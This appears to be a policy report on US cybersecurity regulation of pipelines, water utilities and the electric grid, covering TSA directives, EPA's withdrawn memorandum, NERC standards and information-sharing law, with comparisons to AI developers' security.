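The most serious objection was that some measures could do harm. Companies distinguish information technology, such as office computers and email, from operational technology, the equipment that runs valves and pumps. One measure required operators to reset the passwords on all their industrial systems fairly quickly. According to SecurityWeek's *Updated TSA Pipeline Cybersecurity Requirements Offer More Flexibility*, this is far harder on operational equipment than on an office network, and applying office practices to such equipment can disrupt operations or make them unsafe. The Record's *TSA to change cybersecurity rules for pipelines following industry criticism* quotes Robert Lee, head of the industrial security firm Dragos, saying TSA "has screwed this up" in every sense.

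Denbow even said that the early directives had made pipelines more vulnerable. There is little evidence of actual damage. TSA said that no operator had notified it of a disruption caused by a requirement. That could mean the requirements were harmless, or that operators avoided harmful ones by asking for exemptions.

Denbow also called the timetables unattainable. The short life of the directives caused problems too. Gas utilities plan their spending over several years and have to justify it to the state commissions that oversee customers' rates, but a directive expires after twelve months and its replacement may have different requirements. TSA relaxed one deadline in May 2022, giving companies 24 hours instead of 12 to report an incident.

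The trade associations also said that TSA had not consulted operators properly. The record on this is mixed, because TSA had given the industry drafts to read. In October 2021 Senator Rob Portman and colleagues wrote to the DHS Inspector General, the department's internal auditor, to ask for help because TSA was not giving them information. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Portman Presses TSA Nominee on Ensuring Safe Air Travel*, Portman asked TSA's administrator, David Pekoske, at a hearing the next year why companies had received drafts that the oversight committees had not. Pekoske replied that TSA had offered to brief the committees on the July directive and believed it had done so.

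The Inspector General later concluded that TSA had considered the industry's comments and partly addressed them. The operators were therefore complaining about how much TSA listened, while Portman complained that Congress had been left out.

Companies also wanted to know more about the threat that justified the orders. Railways, which received their own directive in December 2021, complained most sharply. Ian Jefferies of the Association of American Railroads told the 2024 hearing that the association had neither known nor been told of any emergency in freight rail. TSA officials answered that they had given industry classified briefings and that a special unit shared threat reports with company staff who held security clearances.

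Denbow had a different complaint about intelligence. Operators were reporting more sabotage, including explosive devices on pipelines, but TSA kept rating the physical threat as low. The low rating made it harder for utilities to persuade state commissions that security spending was necessary. Government intelligence can therefore help a company's security staff get funding as well as stop attackers.

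### From a list of measures to a company's own plan

The July directive allowed an operator to propose an alternative to any measure, subject to TSA's approval. TSA received more than 380 such requests, nearly four per operator, and they overwhelmed its cybersecurity team.

TSA's list of requirements fitted the pipelines so badly that its staff had to judge hundreds of designs. A prescriptive rule is supposed to spare an agency with few experts that work, because checking a list is easier than judging a design. Officials did learn something from each request about how a real pipeline worked. The head of Xage, a security company with an interest in advertising the approach, says TSA let one large operator put a new layer of access controls over more than 750 sites and leave over 5,000 pieces of existing equipment as they were.

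TSA then held technical roundtables with operators and replaced the July directive on 21 July 2022, a year after issuing it.

| | July 2021 directive | July 2022 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the measures | TSA | The company, in a plan that TSA must approve |
| Passwords on industrial systems | Reset them all within a fairly short time | Set a schedule for resetting them |
| Equipment that cannot meet a requirement | Ask TSA to approve an alternative | Describe other protections in the plan |
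| Secrecy | TSA restricts the text | The text is public, but companies' plans are confidential |

TSA (2022) called the new version performance-based and named four outcomes. Operators must separate their office and industrial networks so that either can keep working safely if an attacker gets into the other. They must control access to critical systems, monitor those systems continuously, and install security updates promptly, starting with the greatest risks. Each company also needs a plan for responding to incidents and a programme for testing its defences.

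Of the four requirements, only network separation is a result, and Colonial had needed it. The other three are types of measures, and the company decides the details. Operators don't have to prove that they could stop a particular kind of attacker, as AI companies would under RAND's security levels. In practice, TSA approves a company's plan and then checks whether the company is following it, which is easier than judging whether the defences would hold. But a company can pass these checks with a mediocre plan.

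Security remained mandatory after the rewrite. Operators had 90 days to submit a plan, and the 2021 measures stayed in force for each company until TSA approved its plan. A company that wanted to escape the password rule therefore had a strong reason to write a plan TSA would accept. But TSA had set no deadline for its own decisions, as Ron Fabela of the security firm SynSaber pointed out, so even a company that submitted its plan promptly could be stuck with the old rules.

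A year later, TSA (2023) tightened the testing requirements. Operators now had to submit an assessment plan for approval every year and report the previous year's results.

### What the auditors found after the orders

The Inspector General published an audit of the two 2021 directives in September 2023. DHS OIG (2023) concluded that the directives should strengthen operators' defences if companies carried them out, but that TSA had not made sure all companies did so on time. HSToday reported that several critical operators had failed to meet at least one requirement of the July directive.

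TSA had used action plans and warning notices to get these companies to comply. Those are the lower steps of the pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, and they work only if officials know who has complied. TSA could not easily tell the auditors which requirements remained unmet. It had no formal tracking system and did not follow up on the companies' assessments of their own defences. The Inspector General recommended a tracking system, follow-up inspections and a permanent rule, and TSA agreed to all three.

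GAO had found much the same weakness in 2018, when the guidelines were voluntary. The emergency power let TSA impose new duties within weeks, but it did not give TSA the people and records needed to check compliance.

TSA's figures had improved by late 2024. It had approved every pipeline operator's implementation plan and 99 per cent of the plans for testing defences. It had finished its initial inspections of pipeline companies in May 2024, 22 months after the rewrite. These figures do not measure how many attacks the plans would stop.

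GAO also found in January 2024 that the directives did not match leading practices against ransomware, the threat that had prompted them. According to ITPro's *TSA failed to meet pipeline cybersecurity recommendations, says US government watchdog*, TSA had yet to act on four of GAO's six cybersecurity recommendations. ITPro dates all six to 2018, but this appears to conflict with GAO's own record, which lists the 2018 recommendations on guidelines, staffing and risk ranking as completed.

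### A permanent rule, still unfinished

The directives expire every year, so TSA has had to keep reissuing them. By mid-2026 it had issued more than twenty on cybersecurity for pipelines and railways, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026).

TSA had meant to replace its emergency orders with an ordinary regulation much sooner. In 2023 it was aiming for a final rule by September 2024, as Burgan reported for MeriTalk, but it had only issued a proposal by November 2024. The rule would cover 115 pipeline facilities and systems, along with 178 railway, transit and bus operators, at an estimated cost of $2.14 billion over ten years. Pipeline operators would still write plans for TSA to approve, and would also have to evaluate the whole company's security every year.

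The public had until February 2025 to comment on the proposed rule. In June 2026 it was still not final, and President Trump's orders to reduce regulation could delay or narrow it. DHS's *2026 Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) lists three rules that TSA planned to issue in the fiscal year ending in September 2026, none of them on pipeline cybersecurity. A separate federal rule on reporting cyber incidents was further along and had reached White House review by October 2026, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

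The industry had been asking for a permanent rule. The American Gas Association's board endorsed "reasonable cybersecurity regulations" in 2021, and during 2023 operators urged TSA to stop regulating through emergency directives. Denbow thought that a rule for pipelines alone would have been finished by late 2023 if TSA had not combined them with railways and buses. The companies were willing to accept legal duties they could plan for, but they disliked orders that could change every year without giving them a formal chance to object.

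Yet the emergency power also let TSA correct its mistake quickly, by replacing the July directive after one year. The ordinary rulemaking process, which began with a call for comments in November 2022, had produced no final rule more than three and a half years later. If TSA had put the password requirement into a regulation, operators might have had to follow it for much longer.

### What moved the operators, and what became of the relationship

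Nobody can separate the effects of the attack, the orders and the rewrite, because all three reached the same companies within 14 months and the orders covered every critical operator. Some companies would surely have spent more on security after seeing what happened to Colonial, even without the orders. But an alarming attack had not been enough a decade earlier, when the Chinese campaign led to better guidelines and new assessments. In 2018, a third of the riskiest systems still had no critical facility on record.

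Most likely, the attack gave TSA the political support to use a power it already had, and the orders then reached the companies that the guidelines had not. Revising the orders made them workable. Pressure alone had led to hundreds of requests for exceptions, and several operators had missed requirements. After TSA let companies choose their own methods, every operator ended up with an approved plan, though TSA also had more than two years to review the plans and follow up with late operators.

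It is much less certain whether pipelines are safer. The attackers who now worry American officials most try to stay hidden, unlike those behind the 2021 ransomware attack. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group active since at least mid-2021, hides in the networks of American infrastructure by using the administrative tools already installed there. The US government believes the group is preparing to cause disruption in a crisis. A pipeline that has run without interruption since 2021 may therefore have good defences, or it may have an undetected intruder who has not yet acted.

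The working relationship suffered and then largely recovered, at least for gas companies. In testimony in 2024, Denbow called the first version of the directives "a textbook case study of what a regulator should not do", but also praised TSA's "genuine collaboration" and credited two decades of contact for the roundtables that led to the rewrite. The blunt criticism makes the praise more believable, though a trade association has reason to flatter its regulator, especially twelve days after the regulator proposed a rule the association hoped to change.

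TSA probably listened partly because of old ties and partly because its staff could not keep up with the requests for exceptions. Because of those ties, the companies' specialists knew whom to call, and some officials already understood why one pipeline differs from another. But TSA held no roundtables before drafting the 2024 proposal, and Denbow blamed this for new requirements on corporate governance and suppliers that the association considered confusing and sometimes impossible to meet.

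The dispute has since shifted to how much information the government should hold. The orders gave TSA incident reports, security plans and test results that it had lacked when the guidelines were voluntary. Operators now fear that hackers will target this collection. Hackers broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans and known weaknesses, which the plants' owners had been required to submit, and CISA took several days to notice. Denbow asked why officials needed to keep such material at all. One solution is for officials to inspect the most sensitive documents at the company and leave them there. AI developers would have the same concern about a government file describing how each stores its model weights.

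## Water utilities, where a federal requirement was stopped in court

TSA could issue its pipeline orders because Congress had given it an emergency power. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees drinking water, had no such power over the cybersecurity of every water utility. In March 2023 it tried to impose a cybersecurity requirement by reinterpreting its existing rules. Three states and two trade associations challenged the requirement in court, and EPA withdrew it that October.

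### What the law already required

The United States has nearly 49,500 community water systems, which supply the same homes all year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026), about 81 per cent of them serve 3,300 people or fewer, but these supply only 7 per cent of customers.

The America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including the security of their computers, and write an emergency plan. They must certify to EPA that they have done both, and review the work every five years. Smaller systems can do this voluntarily. A 2002 law had required utilities to send EPA the assessments themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity of the Municipal Water Sector* (2025). Under the 2018 law they send only the certifications, so EPA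 has to inspect a utility to learn whether its assessment is adequate.

### The memorandum of March 2023

States are the main enforcers of the federal drinking water law. About every three years they carry out a sanitary survey, an on-site inspection of a water system's source, pumps, treatment works and daily operation. On 3 March 2023 EPA told the states in a memorandum to check the cybersecurity of operational technology during these surveys or through an equivalent programme of their own.

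The existing rules told inspectors to examine a water system's "equipment" and "operation". EPA now read those words as covering the computers that run the equipment. This made technical sense, since a hacker who controls the computer controls the pump. But the inspections also cover small systems, for which Congress had kept action voluntary. A state that ignored the new duty could have lost control of its drinking water programme and put federal funding at risk, according to Regulatory Oversight's *EPA Cybersecurity Rule Challenged by States and Water Systems Associations* (2023).

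To issue a new regulation, EPA would have had to publish a draft and consider public comments first. It avoided this by calling the memorandum an interpretation of rules already in force, and took comments only after issuing it. The White House favoured this use of existing powers. In its new national cybersecurity strategy, it complained of a lack of mandates and called for more regulation under existing law, with requests to Congress where necessary, as the law firm Wiley noted in *State Lawsuit Over New Cyber Rule Tees Up Legality of Federal Policy* (2023).

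### The states' legal objection

Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa petitioned the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit on 17 April. They argued that a document giving states and utilities new duties is a rule, whatever EPA calls it, and that the Administrative Procedure Act requires public notice and comment before an agency issues a rule. Mitchell Williams' *Iowa Attorney Generals File Petition for Review* (2023) quotes their complaint that EPA's 2019 guidance did not contain the words "cybersecurity" or "internet".

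The states also denied that EPA had the authority to make such a rule by any procedure. Congress had dealt with water cybersecurity in 2018, when it required assessments only from systems serving more than 3,300 people and did not make utilities give them to state governments. In a later brief, the states also called the memorandum arbitrary. They said EPA had not admitted that it was changing its policy, and had ignored that the inspectors lacked expertise and that surveys three to five years apart were too infrequent to keep up with new threats.

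EPA could have met the procedural objection by starting again with a public draft. But if the states were right that EPA lacked the authority to impose the requirement, Congress would have had to grant it that authority.

### The water associations and the stay

The American Water Works Association (AWWA) and the National Rural Water Association, which represents more than 31,000 utilities, joined the case on the states' side. They argued that Congress had meant EPA to help small systems with cybersecurity rather than regulate them, because those systems lacked the money and staff to comply. They also feared that state public-records laws would force inspectors to release their findings, which would show hackers where to attack.

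EPA knew about the associations' opposition before it issued the memorandum, because national water associations had written in January to ask the agency to withdraw it (NACWA, *EPA Withdraws Drinking Water Cybersecurity Memo*, 2023). The associations did not oppose all regulation. In April 2023 AWWA (2023) said it wanted a system like the energy industry's, with EPA oversight. AWWA was still lobbying for an independent standards organisation in August 2026, which suggests that it was not asking for a different rule simply to delay EPA's.

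On 12 July 2023 the court suspended the memorandum until it could decide the case. Its one-sentence order, in *State of Missouri v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2023), included no reasons. Courts usually grant a stay only if they think the challengers have a fair chance of winning, so the order was a bad sign for EPA, but the court did not rule that the memorandum was illegal.

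The court never made that ruling. On 11 October Radhika Fox, the head of EPA's water office, withdrew the memorandum, citing the litigation. In *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*, Fox asked states to keep reviewing utilities' cybersecurity voluntarily. The state regulators' association, ASDWA, welcomed the decision in *EPA Withdraws Memorandum Requiring Cybersecurity Assessments in Sanitary Surveys*, saying it made room for more collaborative approaches. EPA had been relying on these regulators to carry out the inspections.

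EPA saved time by skipping a rulemaking, but it ended up with no requirement. TSA's pipeline orders, although badly designed, stayed in force while TSA rewrote them. A doubtful legal basis also weakens a requirement before any judge rules on it, because a utility that expects a court to cancel the requirement has good reason to wait before spending money.

### What the 70 per cent figure measures

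EPA could still enforce the 2018 law. In May 2024, its *Enforcement Alert* (2024) reported that over 70 per cent of the systems EPA had inspected since September 2023 were violating the law's basic requirements.

As the Congressional Research Service points out, EPA did not state how many systems it had inspected. It also did not explain how it had chosen them. If inspectors went first to utilities they already suspected, the true share is lower. The figure also covers only the approximately 9,600 systems that serve more than 3,300 people, not the roughly 40,000 smaller ones.

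The violations were mostly paperwork failures, such as a risk assessment or emergency plan with required sections missing. Inspectors also found worse problems on site. Some utilities had never changed default passwords, some had one login for the whole staff, and some had left former employees with access. But EPA did not report how common these problems were, and the 2018 law sets no specific technical standards, so the 70 per cent figure does not show what share of utilities a hacker could break into.

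A 2024 assessment by EPA's Inspector General came closer to measuring that. It covered 1,062 systems that each serve at least 50,000 people and found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 of them, about 9 per cent, which together supply some 26.6 million people. Both findings can be true, because a utility can have an incomplete plan and no serious weakness that the assessment would detect.

EPA rarely punished utilities under the 2018 requirements, which covered about 9,600 systems. It took just over 100 enforcement actions between 2020 and May 2024. In the 2025 fiscal year it carried out 580 compliance checks on community water systems, according to EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative*, and counted 179 checks that covered risk assessments and emergency plans. At 179 a year, it would take more than 50 years to check every system's assessment and plan once. EPA also completed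 419 enforcement actions that year, but these were for violations of any part of the drinking water law, including the rules on lead.

### What voluntary help delivered

EPA also offered utilities free assistance. Between 2023 and March 2024, it assessed the cybersecurity of 191 water and wastewater systems and received only 24 requests from utilities for help with cybersecurity. But its training has drawn participants from more than 3,000 systems since the 2022 fiscal year.

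According to an EPA press release (2026), the agency found vulnerabilities at 277 water systems in 2025 and worked with them on fixes, eliminating 350 vulnerabilities. A repaired vulnerability is better evidence of security than a signed certificate, but these systems make up at most about one in 180 community water systems.

Congress authorised more money than it provided. The 2018 law authorised $25 million a year for 2020 and 2021 to make water systems more resilient, and a 2021 law authorised $10 million a year for new technology, including cybersecurity. Congress appropriated nothing for either. It did fund grants for systems serving at least 10,000 people. The law allowed $50 million a year for these, but EPA announced just over $9 million in August 2025, and that money also has to cover projects to protect against extreme weather. Utilities can also borrow from a much larger federal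 and state loan fund, but it gives priority to the most serious health risks.

The associations had told the court that Congress preferred to assist small utilities rather than regulate them. In practice those utilities got no federal cybersecurity requirement and little dedicated federal money.

### The attacks of July 2026

EPA and other agencies had warned utilities about the weakness that hackers used in July 2026. In an earlier alert, EPA had strongly encouraged utilities to take industrial equipment off the public internet and replace default passwords. On 7 April 2026, four federal agencies warned that hackers linked to Iran were attacking internet-connected controllers, the small computers that operate pumps and valves. The Virginia Department of Health's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026) passed the warning on to utilities and named controllers made by Rockwell Automation.

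The July attackers targeted two older models of Rockwell controllers. They reached them over the internet and changed the devices' network addresses and passwords, so utilities could no longer monitor or control the equipment. From 27 July, utilities in at least seven states reported attacks to the FBI. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) lists flooding and loss of pressure among the effects. When pressure falls, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes.

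Minnesota reported attacks on more than 30 community water systems, and Michigan reported attacks on nine but said all were working safely, according to Construction Dive. Some utilities told customers to boil their water, and some switched to manual operation (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*). CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed systems that hackers had targeted that month (Abdullahi, 2026, *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month*). Officials suspected Iran but had not ruled out that someone else was posing as Iranian hackers (Turan, 2026, *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota*).

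The abandoned memorandum might have prevented some of this. With a survey every three years, state inspectors would have visited most systems by July 2026, and they would have needed little expertise to ask whether a controller was connected to the public internet. But the states had said their inspectors were not ready for the work, and a utility might have fixed the problem slowly or reconnected the equipment later. The attacks are stronger evidence that warnings alone left many systems exposed than that the memorandum would have protected them.

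Utilities shared information once the attacks began. The FBI had reports from seven states within three days, although the federal rule on reporting cyber incidents was not yet final. A utility that has lost control of its pumps needs help and can hardly hide the problem. Utilities have much less reason to report a weakness that nobody has exploited.

The attacks also revived the question of EPA's authority. On 7 August, Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to write cybersecurity requirements into the drinking water law. According to *Summary Water Cyber Shield Act* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, the bill would give the water industry a role in setting the standards, protect the information utilities share with EPA, and prioritize smaller and riskier systems for funding. These provisions address most of the objections from 2023.

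### Why so many utilities fell short

One explanation is that utilities face too little pressure. They certify their own work, EPA seldom checks it, and no federal standard specifies which defences they must install. The National Association of Water Companies (NAWC), which represents private utilities, blamed the July attacks on the lack of uniform standards. NAWC (2026) said that more than 90 per cent of its members had comprehensive cybersecurity plans, while many other utilities lacked basic protections. NAWC has an interest in presenting its members favourably, but EPA's inspection figures also suggest that a legal duty achieves little when a utility can expect decades between checks.

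Another explanation is that utilities lack money and skill. The GAO found that some run old equipment that the manufacturer no longer supports, and that replacing it could interrupt the water supply. Utilities are reluctant to raise water bills to pay for upgrades or specialists. Lack of money explains old controllers better than it explains default passwords, which cost almost nothing to change. But a small utility may have nobody on staff who knows that the password matters, and a fine would not provide that expertise.

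The number of operators makes both problems worse, because neither inspectors nor advisers can reach 49,500 systems often. That number alone cannot explain the 70 per cent figure, which excludes the smallest systems. Small utilities also tend to depend on outside contractors. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar network set-ups provided by third parties, so attackers may have been able to repeat one method against many customers. Officials could also use this dependence, by getting one contractor to fix all its customers' systems.

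Weak enforcement probably explains most of the missing paperwork at the larger utilities, since they already had a legal duty and could get free help. Lack of capacity is a more convincing explanation for the smallest ones, and fining them would mostly take away money they need for repairs.

### Which explanations could apply to AI companies

Frontier AI developers, unlike water utilities, are so few that the 179 checks EPA made in one year would be enough to visit each of them many times. Their suppliers are more numerous, though, and a contractor can expose a developer just as it can a water utility, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview.

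Unlike a small town, the leading developers can pay for ordinary defences and hire people to run them. A lack of skill limits them only against the most capable nation-states. The shortage of skill is more serious in government, at CAISI as it was among state water inspectors.

If a developer neglects defences it could afford, the most plausible of the three explanations is therefore too little pressure. But officials need clear legal authority to apply more. A rich AI company can pay for its own lawsuit, without waiting for states or a trade association to sue, and a court can suspend a requirement for months before deciding whether it is legal.

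## The electric grid, with mandatory standards and protected information sharing

In 2023 the water associations said they wanted a system like the electricity industry's, in which companies help write security rules they must then follow. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) runs that system. It began as a voluntary body after a 1965 blackout across the northeastern United States. A 2005 law let it develop binding standards, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve. NERC's cybersecurity standards became mandatory in 2008, thirteen years before TSA's first pipeline orders.

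Much of what is known about how the system works day to day comes from interviews. *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (Sahin, Sahin et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 22 people who had drafted the standards, implemented them or audited utilities, and who had an average of 15 years' experience. Complaints outnumber praise because nineteen of them had worked on implementation and the interviewers mostly asked about difficulties.

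### How a standard is made

NERC has 14 security standards, on subjects ranging from staff training to suppliers. A new standard starts with a formal request, which may come from FERC. NERC appoints a drafting team of volunteers, the industry votes on their draft, and NERC sends the resulting standard to FERC, which can approve it or order changes. Canadian authorities also have a say, because the grid crosses the border. One drafter said a standard could take two to four years to come into force.

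A slow process can catch mistakes. Another drafter gave the example of black-start generators, small plants that can restart a dead grid without outside power. If they had to meet the full standards, the cost would put them out of business, and the grid would be harder to restart. TSA skipped this kind of consultation when it wrote its password rule for pipelines, and had to replace the rule a year later.

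Relying on volunteers has drawbacks, though. Six interviewees worried that drafting teams lacked expertise, and one thought utilities tended to send people they could spare. On one team, most members worked for suppliers. An interviewee had also seen small utilities join teams just to keep "low-impact" systems, whose failure would do less damage to the grid, out of a standard.

FERC can overrule this kind of self-interest. It has approved new requirements for low-impact systems, including password rules for remote users and measures to detect intruders, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*. FERC can also get standards written faster. When it ordered a standard on monitoring traffic inside utilities' networks, NERC produced one in about a year. One former auditor doubted that the people who wrote it understood how much work it would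 cause.

Some scholars think the industry has too large a role. Macey, Welton and Wiseman (2024), in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, argue that self-regulation made sense when utilities had the necessary expertise, their performance was easy to measure, and their interests matched the public's. They think none of these conditions still holds, partly because of climate change and competition between power companies. Their argument is about grid reliability in general and applies less clearly to cybersecurity, where the companies still know their own equipment best.

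*Beyond regulatory capture* questions whether a regulator could find neutral experts to replace those from the companies. It uses the grid standards to argue that expertise is never separate from politics, because people develop it while negotiating over what to protect and how. If so, removing the companies from the drafting team would also remove some of the knowledge the team needs.

NERC's rules may soon apply to some AI companies directly. In July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to propose mandatory standards for data centres by the end of the year, as POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* reports. The order concerns sudden swings in data centres' electricity use, not the security of the models inside them.

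### Audits and self-reports

NERC's regional partners audit utilities on a regular schedule by reading their documents, visiting sites and interviewing staff. They also make spot checks. Between audits, NERC expects utilities to report their own violations, according to Reed Smith's *NERC's enforcement power* (2019).

Many of the standards are prescriptive, and a utility must prove it met each requirement every time. For example, it must check all its software suppliers for new security updates every 35 days and document the review. Many suppliers do not say which updates concern security, so the utility's staff have to work that out themselves. One interviewee called this probably the industry's biggest waste of time. Another pointed out that a utility is still in violation if it gets 99.9 per cent of its updates right.

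Preparing for an audit takes a lot of work. A consultant told Sahin and colleagues about a company that had spent about 2,000 hours gathering evidence, roughly a year's work for one person. Nine interviewees described mock audits, in which staff rehearse their answers. Sixteen said that some utilities take people away from operations and maintenance to prepare, and sixteen complained that some auditors knew office computers but not the equipment that runs a power grid.

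The prospect of an audit can prompt utilities to find and report violations. In one penalty case, a utility reported all ten of its violations itself, but it found and reported most of them while preparing for an audit it had been notified of (NERC, 2019). This fits the earlier worked example, in which a company reports a problem more readily when officials are likely to find it anyway. It also means that a self-report is not always a sign of openness.

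### A $10 million penalty

In January 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations over four years. It withheld the company's name because the company might still find gaps in its defences. E&E News' *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security* (2019) identified the company, through industry sources, as Duke Energy, which supplied electricity to more than 7 million customers.

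The previous record was $2.7 million, which Pacific Gas & Electric had agreed to pay after leaving sensitive drawings of its grid on the public internet for ten weeks. Many of Duke's violations were less dramatic, such as an inaccurate inventory of computer systems, undocumented changes to equipment and missed annual training. NERC considers the number of violations as well as their severity, and it decided that Duke's violations together posed a serious risk, although none of them caused a power cut.

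The penalty works out to about $79,000 per violation, or less than $1.50 per customer. NERC could have fined Duke much more, since federal law allows fines of more than $1 million a day for each violation. Duke also agreed to involve senior managers in security, set up a central compliance department and hold yearly drills. These commitments may have mattered more than the money, because NERC blamed the violations on poor management and on Duke treating compliance and security as separate things.

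Duke had reported most of the violations itself, according to the trade news site CIO Dive. Self-reporting can reduce a utility's penalty but does not rule one out. Other companies could conclude from the case that years of neglect will eventually be expensive, but they could also conclude that reporting their own violations can lead to a record fine.

Most of the people Sahin and colleagues interviewed drew the first lesson. One said the fine "definitely got the industry's attention". Of the 22 interviewees, 17 thought financial penalties were essential, and 12 thought the existing ones were too weak to deter every company. Seven said the effect depended on the utility's size and resources, and one of them thought small utilities might care more than large ones with more money.

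### What the number of violations shows

Utilities break the security standards more often than any other grid rules. In 2025 five of these standards accounted for more than 800 violations, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025*. The most-violated rule on grid operations and planning had 89. A company with thousands of devices that need frequent updates has many chances to miss one, so the higher count does not show that utilities care less about security than about maintenance.

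Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. WECC oversees the western grid, and its *Oversight Trends Update* says that self-reports about low-impact systems have kept rising since new requirements for them began in 2020. It lists several factors that affect such numbers, including how well companies catch their own mistakes and whether a standard has just changed. A utility that improves its checks may therefore report more violations while becoming safer.

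NERC's backlog of unresolved violations fell by nearly half in 2025, but that mainly shows how quickly it closes cases. FERC's audits in the 2025 fiscal year found that most of the security procedures they examined met the standards, but also found some possible violations and remaining risks, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025*. FERC evidently wanted better measures, because in December 2024 it ordered NERC to provide figures on how well its standards programme and its enforcement were working, according to NERC's *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2025).

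### Whether compliance has made the grid safer

According to CIRI's *Regulating Complex Critical Infrastructure Risks* (2019), Aaron Clark-Ginsberg and Rebecca Slayton concluded that the standards had reduced many cybersecurity risks but not all, and may sometimes have made matters worse.

The password rule shows how a standard can hold security back. It requires at least eight characters, of three or more types, and regular password changes. Security specialists now prefer long, simple passphrases, but one former auditor told Sahin and colleagues that the standard does not allow them. A utility that switched to passphrases would then fail its audit.

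Critics have long said that utilities do the compliance paperwork and nothing more. The interviews partly support this. Ten interviewees thought that preparing for audits took more effort than it was worth for security, and some utilities hired staff mainly to handle documents. Duke's case adds some evidence, since NERC found that the company had separated compliance from security.

Yet all 22 interviewees, including those who complained most, said the standards give the industry a basic level of security. They had little reason to praise the standards, although people who have worked with them for 15 years may not want to call them useless. The standards most likely forced neglectful utilities to adopt basic defences and took some time away from more useful work at companies that already had them.

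Newer standards let utilities choose more of their own methods, which suits large companies better than small ones. One interviewee said that small utilities want NERC to tell them exactly what to do, while large ones have people who can figure it out. Sahin and colleagues suggest making the required result binding and adding optional detailed steps for companies that need them. Frontier AI developers are more like the large utilities, though a start-up with a capable model might need the detailed steps.

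Fourteen interviewees also wanted auditors to visit utilities less often if they did well on their last audit and sooner if they did badly. This is close to what Scholz recommended, because it rewards a cooperative company without lowering the standard. It would also free auditors' time for the utilities most likely to have problems.

### Reporting an attack to the organisation that issues fines

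NERC also runs the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), through which power companies warn one another about attacks. This creates a conflict. Suppose a utility discovers that a hacker got in through a device with a missing update. Other utilities need to know so they can check their own devices. But the missing update may be a violation, and the utility would be reporting it to the organisation that could fine the company.

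NERC keeps the centre separate from its enforcement staff, and the centre's employees may not tell those staff what a utility has shared. The utility can still be fined, because NERC expects it to report any violation through the usual channel and auditors may find it anyway. But warning other companies should not increase its chance of a fine.

The separation is less clear in practice. The standards also require utilities to send the centre certain incident reports, so the same office receives both voluntary warnings and compulsory notices. A barrier between two parts of one organisation encourages sharing only if outsiders trust it.

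Eight of the people Sahin and colleagues interviewed said that mistrust between utilities and agencies discourages prompt reporting. One explained that utilities have seen few clear examples of what happens after they report, and fear the consequences. Two others worried that the recipient might not keep the information safe. The interviewers asked about incident reporting in general, so it isn't clear from the answers how much utilities trust the E-ISAC in particular.

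Auditors' behaviour also affects trust. Four interviewees said that utilities stop talking openly when an auditor hunts for technical violations. One said that punishing small things "only causes people to want to hide what they are doing". The separation cannot solve this, because it covers only what utilities tell the centre, not what they tell auditors.

Utilities also face several obstacles to reporting that are unrelated to punishment. The standards require them to report attempts to break in, but all 22 interviewees found it unclear which attempts count. A large utility may see thousands of suspicious connections a day, and one interviewee said a utility could report a lot of noise or nothing at all. Once a utility confirms that an attacker has got in, it has one hour to report. Many utilities have nobody watching their systems at night, and their first concern is to stop the attack.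 One drafter said that utilities will be slower to report if the agency has nobody who can help them fix the problem.

It is hard to tell whether the separation has led utilities to share more. The number of reports depends on trust, but also on how many attacks occur, how many the utilities notice and what the rules require them to report. A convincing test would compare similar utilities with and without the protection, but the whole industry has had the same arrangement. The case for separation therefore rests mainly on the reasoning that it removes an incentive to withhold information, and on the fear that the interviewees described.

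### The 2015 law that protects sharing

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives similar protection to companies in every industry. It covers technical details of threats, and of defences against them, that a company voluntarily shares with the government or other companies.

Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists the law's main protections. Companies are exempt from antitrust liability for sharing information with one another under the law. The public cannot obtain the shared information through freedom-of-information requests, and companies do not give up trade secrets or legal privilege by sharing it. Federal agencies may use the information only for cybersecurity purposes. Mayer Brown (2025) adds that the law restricts how regulators can use it, much as NERC restricts what its centre can pass on.

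Congress gave the law a ten-year life and then failed to agree on a long renewal.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The law expired as a government shutdown began |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress renewed it until 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | After another brief lapse, Congress renewed it until 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | Congress extended it into December as part of a stopgap funding bill |

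The current extension expires on 11 December 2026. The House has passed a defence bill that would renew the law through 2035, but the Senate had not passed its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has held up a separate renewal because he wants it to address free speech concerns, as Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports.

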